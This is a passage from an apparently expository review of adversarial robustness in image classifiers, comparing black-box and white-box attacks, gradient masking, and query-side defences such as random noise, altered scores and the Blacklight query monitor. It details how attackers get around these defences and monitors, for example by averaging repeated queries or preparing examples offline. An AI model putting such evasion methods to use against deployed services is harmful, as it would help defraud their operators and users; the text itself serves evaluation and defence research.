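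The comparison between GeoDA and HopSkipJump is better evidence for flatness than the robustness gain is. Both attacks were run on the same trained network with the same boundary distances, so the difference between them has to come from how they search. But this evidence depends on the two being about equal on the ordinary network, which other tests contradict. The table gives median L2 distances on ordinary ResNet-50s from the original GeoDA tests in 2020 and the *CGBA* tests in 2023.

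| Queries | HopSkipJump, 2020 | GeoDA, 2020 | HopSkipJump, 2023 | GeoDA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 13.42 | 8.41 |
| 5,000 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| 20,000 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.79 | 2.20 |

GeoDA beat HopSkipJump at every query budget in the 2020 comparison. In the 2023 comparison, it was ahead up to 5,000 queries and behind from 10,000. GeoDA can clearly beat HopSkipJump on a network without adversarial training, so its lead on the adversarially trained network is weaker evidence than it appears.

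The choice of search patterns may also explain the difference. The 2023 tests restricted GeoDA to smooth patterns, a restriction HopSkipJump doesn't have. The 2020 figures in the table come from the unrestricted version of GeoDA, and Rahmati and colleagues don't say which version they used in 2021. Robust and ordinary networks respond to different spatial frequencies, so the restriction could have helped GeoDA more on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one.

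DeepFool starts at the original picture, so its iteration counts don't depend on the choice of starting image. On the adversarially trained network, it crossed a distance 17 times as large in half as many steps as on the ordinary one, which is good evidence that the trained network's scores are closer to linear. The ordinary network's count is less certain, because its median in the 2020 tests was two iterations instead of four. The 2018 PGD results independently support the same conclusion about linearity. But a white-box attacker reads the gradient from the weights, so these results can't show how many queries an attacker without the weights would need to estimate it.

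A better experiment would use white-box access to start the attacks on both networks at the same relative distance. For each image, the experimenter would measure the distance r to the boundary, start the query attack 10r from the image, and count the queries needed to get within 1.5r. On a flat boundary, this takes about 3,900 label probes for a CIFAR-10 image, whatever the value of r. If the attack needed clearly fewer queries on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, the trained network's boundary would be easier to search. The experimenter could also compare each estimated normal with the true one, computed from the weights, to see whether better estimates were the reason.

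### Attacks that adapt to curvature

Rahmati and colleagues predicted that attackers could exploit the flatter boundaries of adversarially trained models. The attack in *CGBA* tries to do this while still working on curved boundaries. Like GeoDA, it estimates the normal at a boundary point. It then searches along a semicircle, as SurFree does, but in the plane containing the estimated normal instead of a random direction. On a flat boundary, this finds the closest point in that plane even when the estimate is off, whereas GeoDA's straight path would miss it. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original as the current adversarial example, so a round can't make the result worse.

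A variant, CGBA-H, handles more sharply curved decision boundaries. From the original picture, it first tries the direction halfway between the current boundary point and the estimated normal, then keeps halving the angle to the boundary point until the model misclassifies the input. It then searches in a straight line towards the original picture. This matters most in targeted attacks, where the target class may occupy only a narrow region. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the median targeted distance after 20,000 queries was 4.03 for CGBA-H, 5.38 for CGBA and 7.99 for HopSkipJump. In untargeted attacks, CGBA did slightly better than CGBA-H, with a distance of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

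Both attacks also did much better than their competitors against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, in a test on 200 images. The paper calls the network's flatter boundary "one plausible explanation". But CGBA had a large lead on the ordinary network too, where its untargeted distance was 0.59, compared with 1.79 for HopSkipJump. Showing that CGBA benefits from flatness would require a larger relative lead on the adversarially trained network.

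Sun's attack estimates the curvature as it runs and adjusts its search path to match. In targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 62.78, about 2% lower than CGBA-H's 63.91. Sun didn't test it on robust models.

Other query attacks do well on robust models without using curvature explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) tested the RIBA attack on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. On 100 pictures, with 10,000 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 8/255, RIBA matched the success rate of PGD with 10,000 gradient steps. An attacker without the weights can come close to white-box results on a highly robust model, although the test doesn't show whether a flat boundary made this easier.

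### From distance to queries

The robustness gain compares two models by distance at a fixed number of queries, while query cost compares them by the number of queries at a fixed perturbation budget. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same models.

The flat-boundary formula can roughly convert DeepFool's distances into query counts. At an L2 budget of 10, a label-only attacker would need about 100 queries on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 36,000 on the adversarially trained one, roughly 340 times as many. At a budget of 4, the attacker would need about 650 and 1.1 million queries, an increase of more than 1,600 times. Both increases are far greater than the 17-fold increase in distance because the query count grows at least as fast as the square of the distance to the boundary.

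These ratios are probably too high for real attacks, which use many queries getting away from the starting image even on an ordinary network. HopSkipJump took about 5,000 queries, not 650, to reach a median distance of 4 on the ordinary ResNet-50. Dividing the formula's estimate for the trained network by 5,000 still gives a ratio of about 200. The ratio would fall to 17 only if a flatter boundary cut the number of queries the search needs by more than a factor of ten.

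The ratio between the two networks' query counts depends heavily on the distance budget. If the budget is so large that the starting image already lies within it, both networks take almost no queries to fool. After 5,000 queries, GeoDA's median distance on the ordinary network was 3.35. If DeepFool's 3.618 is close to the true boundary distance for a typical picture on the adversarially trained network, no number of queries would bring the median there down to 3.35.

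## When does a black-box attack beat a white-box one?

The comparisons so far mostly used white-box attacks that came close to the true boundary distance. On some models, gradient attacks do much worse, and an attacker who only sends queries fools the model on more inputs. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them.

A black-box attack can beat a particular white-box attack, but not the best possible one. Someone who holds the weights can run the model privately as often as they like, so they can carry out any query attack too. In published comparisons, the white-box attack nearly always follows gradients. If a query attack beats it, the gradient method has failed, but an attacker with the weights can still try other methods.

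### Masking in one dimension

Suppose an attacker can change an input by any amount t between −1 and 1. A model's lead is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, so the model errs once its lead is negative. The table gives the lead of three invented models. Negative changes fool none of them, and leave the masked model's lead at exactly 1.

| Change t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
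|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Masked model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Robust model | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

The ordinary and masked models have the same boundary distance, 0.75. At t = 0, a gradient attacker finds a slope of −1.33 on the ordinary model and follows it across the boundary. On the masked model the slope is zero, so the attacker does not move and wrongly concludes that the model is robust. A score-based attacker who estimates the slope from tiny changes in t, as in NES, also gets zero. But an attacker who queries t = −1 and t = 1 fools the masked model by the second query.

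Random restarts also help. In this example, one random start in four lands on the slope beyond t = 0.5. In a picture with thousands of values, useful slopes can be much harder to hit by chance.

The score surface can also mislead an attacker without being flat. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, use the example of an attacker trying to maximize

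1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)².

An attacker who starts at x = −2 and climbs in small steps stops at x = −1, where the value is 1. The highest value is about 5.8, near x = 1.4, but reaching it means first going downhill. Their remedy is to add λ(x + 2)² and gradually lower λ from 1 to 0. At λ = 1 the sum has only one peak, so the attacker climbs past x = −1. In their attack on image classifiers, the added term is the squared distance between the model's class probabilities for the altered and original images.

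Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found a different shape. On networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply close to the input and then quickly fell, so an attacker who took one large step landed beyond the spike. One network, trained on one-step adversarial examples, had 77.0% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 71.0% on unaltered pictures. PGD, which takes small steps, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gradient masking can therefore work against one attack and not another, and Gomes argues for measuring the degree of masking.

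### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the model contains a step such as rounding that has no useful slope, or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from models that use fresh random numbers on every run, so a gradient computed on one run may not suit the next.
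- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously as they pass through a very long computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans up a picture before classifying it.

An attacker with the weights can work around each kind of unusable gradient. If gradients are shattered, the attacker can run the real model forwards but use a smooth approximation of the problem step when computing the gradient (a technique called BPDA). If gradients are random, the attacker can average them over many runs. If they vanish or explode, the attacker can describe the input with different variables that avoid the long computation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

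One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and most tiny changes leave the row unchanged. Combined with adversarial training, this defence kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' white-box attack. Adversarial examples prepared on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a sign of masking. BPDA then reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original white-box test had therefore overestimated accuracy under attack by at least 50 percentage points, and the black-box attack revealed only 13 of them.

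Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots that became so confident in training that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 0 and 1. The gradients became zero, so the models looked more robust than they were until the researchers changed the attack's loss.

### RayS and the five CIFAR-10 models

Label-only attacks don't use the model's scores. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) describes one for the L∞ norm that moves every colour value up or down by the same amount. The attacker starts with every value moving up, then reverses the direction of one block of values at a time, using smaller blocks at each stage. After each reversal, the attacker queries the new direction at the shortest distance that has fooled the model so far. If the model gives the correct label, the attacker discards the reversal after that single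 query. Otherwise, the attacker uses a binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

Chen and Gu tested five defended CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. Two models used established methods, standard adversarial training and TRADES. The other three used newer variants whose inventors reported record robustness. The table gives accuracy under each attack. PGD-100 and CW-100 are 100-step gradient attacks. PGD-100 uses the cross-entropy loss, and CW-100 uses the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. SignHunter and Square are score-based attacks that use the same two losses.

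| Model | PGD-100 | SignHunter | CW-100 | Square | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 61.9% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 67.3% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

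On the first two models, accuracy under RayS was within 4 percentage points of accuracy under PGD-100. On the other three, it was 18 to 28 points lower under RayS, far more than sampling error could explain with 1,000 images. The three models that looked most robust under PGD-100 were the least robust under RayS. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of accuracies is −0.5, although five models are too few for the exact value to mean much.

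Even the RayS figures overstated the robustness of the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation models. In Gomes's tests at nearly the same budget, AutoAttack left both models with 39.0% accuracy.

Chen and Gu also report an average decision boundary distance, which is the shortest distance at which the attack fooled the model, averaged over all test images. Like other distances reported for label-only attacks, it avoids censored query counts. With RayS, it was 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES. For the other three, it was between 0.029 and 0.031, although their accuracies under PGD-100 spanned 15 points.

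The measure gives only an upper bound on the true average, and it depends heavily on the attack. On the adversarially trained model, it was 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.202 with Sign-OPT.

### Why seeing the scores didn't help

The table also shows that a black-box attack can fail in the same way as a gradient attack. On the three newer models, SignHunter stayed within about 3 points of PGD-100, and Square stayed within half a point of CW-100. The two attacks in each pair use the same loss, and Chen and Gu argue that the losses themselves were misleading.

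Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Take two altered pictures that both have p = 0.4. In one, the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.6 equally, at about 0.07 each. In the other, a single wrong class has 0.39. The second picture is almost misclassified, but both have a cross-entropy of 0.92, so an attacker using cross-entropy to compare them has no reason to prefer it.

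The margin loss distinguishes these two pictures, but Chen and Gu argue that it can mislead attackers in similar ways. For example, a small margin doesn't guarantee that the boundary is close, because the scores may level off before the boundary. A RayS attacker compares pictures that are already on the boundary, so the closer one is better.

The label-only attack did better than SignHunter and Square with less information, for the same reason that a query attack can beat a gradient attack. Those two attacks didn't have to use the scores, but they used them to choose which changes to keep.

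### Square Attack as a check on white-box results

Square still works on many models whose gradients are useless. It changes colour values by the full budget, so it can find drops in the score beyond a flat region. The table gives the accuracy of four MNIST models or settings with masked gradients from the *Square Attack* paper. Logit pairing and logit squeezing are defences that restrict the model's raw class scores. The last two rows show a model that was adversarially trained for L∞ and tested at L2 budgets.

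| Model and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, L∞ 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, L∞ 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| L∞-trained, L2 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| L∞-trained, L2 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |

The gradient attack used 10,000 random restarts in the first two rows and 100 in the last two. It could break the logit defences, but only with a very large number of restarts. Square did about as well in one run of at most 20,000 queries.

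Square was also competitive on robust MNIST models tested under the norm they were trained for. On a TRADES model, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the best white-box attack then known, which reached 93.33%. On a model with standard adversarial training, it came within 0.12 points of the best white-box result. These runs used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, for a total of up to a million queries per image, so they provide little evidence of how many queries a realistic attack would need.

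*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* added Square to AutoAttack's three gradient attacks so that the attacks would complement one another. A defence that disables all three gradient attacks may still fail against Square's random search. The paper tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than originally reported.

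### What a black-box win proves

If a black-box attack leaves lower accuracy than a white-box attack on the same images and with the same budget, the white-box figure overstates robust accuracy by at least the difference. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of masked gradients, but a small gap may only mean that the white-box attack used too few steps or restarts.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used a gap of at least 8 points between ten-step PGD and Square to identify masking. They trained CIFAR-100 models with TRADES, changing only the random seed, and compared a regular run with an unstable one:

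| Run | Unaltered pictures | PGD-10 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Someone choosing between these models by PGD-10 would pick the unstable one, which has about half the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Seven of ten runs with these settings were unstable. With double the batch size, the number of images used in each training step, none of ten were unstable, and with half the batch size all ten were. Li and colleagues' results mean that a check on one TRADES model, such as Chen and Gu's, doesn't guarantee the same result for other models trained by the same method.

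*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports a more extreme case. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and trained only that network, very slowly, for at most one pass through the data. White-box accuracy rose from 0% to 88% under PGD, and was still 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Under Square, a query attack, accuracy was 1% with or without the denoiser.

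PGD left only 5% when it used slopes estimated from queries, although it had failed with exact gradients. A likely reason is that measuring the score at two separated points smooths out small irregularities between them. In the one-dimensional example, the same approach would work if the points were far enough apart to reach beyond the flat region.

Other recent tests have exposed masking in the same way. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that Square beat the white-box attacks on a defence called CAAA, and that RayS did the same on another, SODEF. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of using the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56% at a very large L2 budget of 7.0. Successive gradients on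 the new model often pointed in opposing directions, so the attacker's steps partly cancelled out.

Zou and colleagues found no such benefit under Square, with 12.0% accuracy for the new model and 11.6% for the ordinary one. But these figures came from a separate AutoAttack run and look like running totals after each attack, so they may not describe Square alone. The group's transfer tests give clearer evidence. The new model had 48.8% accuracy on adversarial examples built on it and 8.3% on those built on the ordinary model, so an attacker without the new model's weights would have done much better than one who followed its gradients.

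A black-box attack's win is also valid only if the test was implemented correctly. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected an earlier version of their attack because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. They recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

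### When the query attack finds nothing

Even when a black-box attack does worse than the white-box one, the white-box figure may be wrong, because both attacks may have missed most of the adversarial examples. Gomes ran SPSA, a black-box attack that resembles NES, against the adversarial interpolation model. Accuracy was 73.0% under SPSA and 73.5% under PGD, but 39.0% under AutoAttack. On another network, accuracy was 41.0% under SPSA, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. A tester who compared only SPSA and PGD would have found no clear sign of masking in either model.

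The choice of attack matters just as much among label-only attacks. On the three newer models in Chen and Gu's tests, HopSkipJump clearly beat PGD-100 only on the adversarial interpolation model, where it cut accuracy to 70.5%, compared with 75.3% for PGD-100. Sign-OPT left accuracy at 84% or higher on all five models, so it would not have exposed a weakness in any of them.

Some recent papers still infer too much from failed black-box attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested a family of classifiers that compare inputs with training examples. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type except Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that the others don't mask their gradients. But it ran SPSA with only 16 random samples per gradient estimate, and Gomes missed masking even with 256. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive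 Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) treats low success rates for Square and HopSkipJump as evidence of genuine robustness, although it stopped Square at 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump at 3,000.

Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterated ones, larger budgets do not raise the success rate, an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They suggest at least 100,000 samples per input for the last check. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) applied the full checklist to its own defence but drew only 100 samples, and its only black-box test used examples made on another model.

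Errors can go unnoticed when researchers skip these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference accepted although it had not been tested against a gradient-free or label-only attack. One version of its code rounded inputs to eight levels, which made every gradient zero, and it appeared to keep 90% accuracy under PGD. When Carlini removed the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. In another version, a faulty rounding function made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples.

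A more direct check is to test the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced a defended model's last layer and trained the new one so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found one for only 60% of inputs, so it was too weak to support the robustness claim. On CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but 10.9% under a stronger attack designed for it.

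Since 2021, AutoAttack has automatically checked for models that its standard version may not suit. If it detects random outputs, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call "easy-to-miss", and suggests a version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so a tester who follows the suggestion no longer runs Square. Adding Square back may not be enough, because Boytsov and colleagues found that it also did poorly when the model answered each query with one of several masked networks chosen at random.

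## When is a model costly to query but weak in a white-box test?

Some defences raise the number of queries an attacker needs by making the model's answers less useful for finding adversarial examples. They don't move the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples remain. An attacker who has the weights doesn't depend on the model's answers, and the model can therefore still do badly in a white-box test.

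Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared adversarial training with adding random noise to a network's internal values, using a small CIFAR-10 network. Under the Square attack, with up to 1,000 queries per picture, the adversarially trained network had 32.5% accuracy and an ordinary network with added noise had 37.6%. Judged by Square alone, the noisy network would be slightly more robust. They give no white-box figures for this comparison, but they assume in their analysis that the noise leaves the average output unchanged. If so, every adversarial example for the ordinary network without noise also works on the noisy one.

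### Random noise

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes random noise defence (RND), which adds fresh noise to every query. The service receives x and classifies x + νv, where v has independent standard normal components and ν sets the strength of the noise. This makes the returned scores noisy, so a score-based attacker keeps some steps that hurt the attack and discards some that help it.

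Suppose the true difference between two scores and the noise in the comparison are both normally distributed, and the noise is R times as large. The attacker then makes the wrong choice with probability arctan(R) / π. Nguyen and colleagues prove a result of the same form. Repeating each query k times and averaging the answers divides the noise by √k. The table starts from R = 10.

| Repeats of each query | Noise relative to signal | Wrong choices |
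|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 40% |
| 100 | 1 | 25% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3% |

The attacker needs about 100 repeats just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. But the attacker can also take larger trial steps, which increase the signal without increasing the noise. When NES used trial steps as large as the defender's noise, both 0.01, it succeeded on almost all of Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pictures. However, steps that are too large make the gradient estimate less accurate.

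Noise that hides the effect of a small trial step barely affects a finished adversarial example. In a linear classifier with score w·x + b, noise of scale ν typically shifts the score by ν‖w‖. An L∞ attacker can move every pixel value by ε in its most harmful direction. If the weights are roughly normal, this shifts the score by about ε√(2d/π)‖w‖, or 44ε‖w‖ for a CIFAR-10 picture. With ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the values Qin and colleagues used, the attacker's shift is about 110 times the noise's. Deep networks aren't linear, but the calculation suggests why this defence should do little against an attacker who can compute the gradient.

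Qin and colleagues' main results don't include white-box accuracy. RSE is still the clearest case of a model with both white-box and query-based results. In Dong and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 23.5% under BIM, a white-box attack, and 79.7% under NES, a query-based attack.

RND also gave limited protection against query attackers who adjusted their step size and averaged the results of up to ten repeated queries. On a CIFAR-10 network, Square failed on 2% of pictures with no defence, 11.6% with RND and 49.9% with adversarial training. But ECO, another score-based attack, failed on 68.8% with RND and 48.4% with adversarial training.

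The theory behind RND is weaker than it may appear. Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows as (1 + √2·ν/μ)², where μ is the size of the attacker's trial step. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that an upper bound only shows how many queries are enough. Proving that a defence works requires a lower bound.

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to hidden features, the values a network computes between the input and the scores. They show that the attacker makes more mistakes when the loss is more sensitive to those features relative to the input. The defender can therefore choose a layer that gives more protection for the same drop in ordinary accuracy. On DeiT, a vision transformer for ImageNet, the noise raised accuracy under the Square attack with 10,000 queries from 0.0% to 69.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.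 If the noise leaves the average output unchanged, the noisy network's true robust accuracy is still 0%, because Square fooled the undefended network on every picture.

Averaging removed much of this protection on a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 network. With a total of 10,000 queries, Square left 58.4% accuracy when it used one answer per input and 23.1% when it averaged ten. When the noise was added to the input instead, averaging lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2%. Averaging doesn't help every attack, because it leaves fewer queries for new steps. On ImageNet, with the same query limit, it slightly increased NES's failure rate against RND, from 76.2% to 78.1%.

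### Scores that mislead the search

The defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) keeps the predicted label but changes the scores that the service returns. Let L be the true margin between the highest score and the second highest. Fu and colleagues write the simplest version as

returned margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where τ is the length of an interval and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, true margins of 5, 3 and 1 appear as 1, 3 and 5. An attacker who tries to reduce the returned margin therefore increases the true one and moves away from the decision boundary.

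The attacker can defeat this version by searching for larger margins instead. A second version, AAA-sine, reverses the returned margin in alternate stretches, so neither strategy works throughout. But *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) and Fu and colleagues both show that an attacker can switch direction whenever the search stalls.

Fu and colleagues' own defence divides each interval into narrow bands. The returned margin rises with the true margin in half the bands and falls in the other half, so a small step can land in either kind of band. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images under three variants of Square, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries.

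| Attacker's search rule | No defence | AAA, simplest version | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switch direction when stalled | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept worse steps | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

None of these defences changes a label, so every adversarial example for the undefended network also fools the defended ones. Therefore, the true robust accuracy in all four columns is at most 1.6%. The main results include no white-box test, but a white-box attacker could lower accuracy to this level by running Square on a private copy of the undefended network.

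Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% accuracy as their defence's worst case, but the search rule behind that figure is a weak attack, since it left 58.1% accuracy even with no defence. A stronger attack designed for this defence might reduce accuracy much further.

Results from Dashtbani and colleagues show how much AAA can increase the number of queries an attack needs. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square fooled the model on every picture, with 115 queries on average. AAA-sine reduced the success rate to 45.8%. When the attack switched direction after ten failed steps, its success rate rose to 81.4%, with a mean of 2,946 queries per successful attack. If each failure used the full limit of 10,000 queries, the attack needed about 5,200 queries per success in total, or 45 times as many as on the undefended network. Robust accuracy stayed at about 0%.

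Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the scores by a new random number for each query, which preserves the label and the order of the classes. When the attacker averaged ten answers, the Square attack's success rate rose from 40.5% to 55.5%. They acknowledge that enough repeats could remove the effect of the randomness.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, alter a model's scores in the same way each time a picture is queried, so an attacker can't remove the change by averaging. They use the model's gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in the wrong direction. With up to 1,000 queries per picture, the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. The returned probabilities also become less useful to honest users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the class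 probabilities totalled 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2.

They also tested an ImageNet transformer with two attacks meant to overcome altered scores, and took the higher success rate, 30.1%, as the worst case. But the unmodified Square attack reached 33.8% on the same network, so neither attack was well adapted to this defence.

A label-only attacker can ignore altered scores. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the label-only attack SignFlip reduced a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.5% without a defence and 20.4% with AAA. At best, changing the scores can raise the number of queries needed to that of a label-only attack. In the flat-boundary case for CIFAR-10 with r = 0.5ε, this would only double the number, although the gap between score-based and label-only attacks is often wider in practice.

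Random noise affects label-only attacks because it can change the label near the decision boundary. Input noise raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under SignFlip to 85.5%. But SignFlip isn't designed for unreliable labels, so an attack built for them, such as PopSkipJump, would be a better test.

### Noise only where the model is unsure

Noise strong enough to disrupt the PopSkipJump attack also causes many mistakes on ordinary images. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) report that RND with ν = 0.07 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack by almost 13% but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by almost 30%.

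One proposed method applies a defence only when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold. At the decision boundary, the top two classes have equal probability, so neither can exceed one half. A label-only attacker has to explore this region, while the model classifies most ordinary pictures with much more confidence. Across several defences, the method improved accuracy under PopSkipJump by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy loss of at most 2%. Under SurFree, it improved accuracy by up to 34%.

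Zimmer and colleagues give no white-box figure for these models in their main comparison, and note that most randomised defences don't work against white-box attacks. An attacker with the weights can also exploit a weakness specific to this defence by continuing past the decision boundary until the model is confident in the wrong label. If that point is within the perturbation budget, the defence never activates.

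### Unknown preprocessing

Many services crop, shrink or compress a picture before classifying it. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on changes that never reach the model. For example, a service that crops a 256 × 256 picture to its central 224 × 224 pixels discards 23% of the pixels, so changing only those has no effect.

Shrinking a picture before classifying it also gives the attacker more dimensions to search. Suppose a service averages each 2 × 2 block of a 448 × 448 picture to produce a 224 × 224 one. By the flat-boundary formula, an attacker who changes every pixel independently needs four times as many queries as one who changes each block uniformly. The classifier is the same in both cases, so an attacker who works out the preprocessing no longer needs the extra queries.

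Dong and colleagues' JPEG model kept only 2 to 3% accuracy under both BIM and NES, so compression alone offered almost no protection at that perturbation budget and query limit.

Random preprocessing has the same weaknesses as random noise. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a defence that randomly transforms each picture many times and uses a second classifier to interpret the outputs. The defence's inventors tested it with white-box and query attacks but not with substitute models, although it built on an earlier randomised defence that other researchers had already broken.

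### Query monitoring

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries themselves. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) does this by looking for similar pictures, since a query attacker has to submit many of them. It computes a fingerprint for each query, which is a small set of codes derived from parts of the picture. Similar pictures share many of these codes, so *Blacklight* flags a query if its fingerprint matches an earlier one closely enough.

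Most of the attacks Li and colleagues tested need thousands of queries, but the monitor usually detected them after two to six. Boundary Attack took longer to detect, though still fewer than 40 queries on average. Blocking the attacker's account wouldn't be enough, because an attacker may share progress between many accounts. The service therefore rejected every flagged query, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%.

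The monitor doesn't change the classifier, so white-box accuracy is the same with or without it. An attacker who has the weights can prepare an adversarial example privately and submit it once, so the monitor has no earlier query to match it against. Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who learned the exact gradient from each query. The monitor detected every attack that imitated the white-box Carlini-Wagner method, but only 81% of those that imitated PGD.

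It is therefore important to specify what a query test measures. Monitoring and altered scores are part of the service, as is any preprocessing the service applies before the picture reaches the model. Noise on hidden features is added inside the network, but anyone with a copy of the weights can turn it off. The effect of adversarial training is stored in the weights, so it remains in every copy. A researcher who sends queries through the service measures all of these together, so the result may not describe the classifier alone.

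### Is query cost a form of security?

Qin and colleagues argue that companies mainly need to worry about query attacks, because outsiders usually can't see a model's weights or training data. On this view, making attacks require more queries provides real security. Doing so may also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. On their ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary accuracy was 74.9% without a defence, 73.0% with RND and 61.6% with adversarial training.

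Whether the extra cost deters an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. At the 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, AAA would have raised the cost of a successful attack in Dashtbani and colleagues' test from about $0.17 to $8. That could deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial examples, but probably not someone who needs one to commit a valuable fraud. A monitor that rejects similar queries is a stronger deterrent, since the attacker gains nothing by paying for more of those queries.

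Critics of such defences argue that their protection is fragile. It can disappear if the weights leak or an attacker designs a search that accounts for the defence, as happened with AAA. An attacker with a good substitute model may need few queries, as with the BASES attack on Djilani and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50. That network had no query defence, but altering its scores wouldn't have removed its adversarial examples, and mild noise would probably have left most of them effective.

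Qin and colleagues don't test attacks that use substitute models, because these usually assume access to the target's training data, which is hard to get in practice. That is reasonable for a model trained on private data, but much less convincing for a service built on a public model or dataset, where an attacker can easily find a close substitute.

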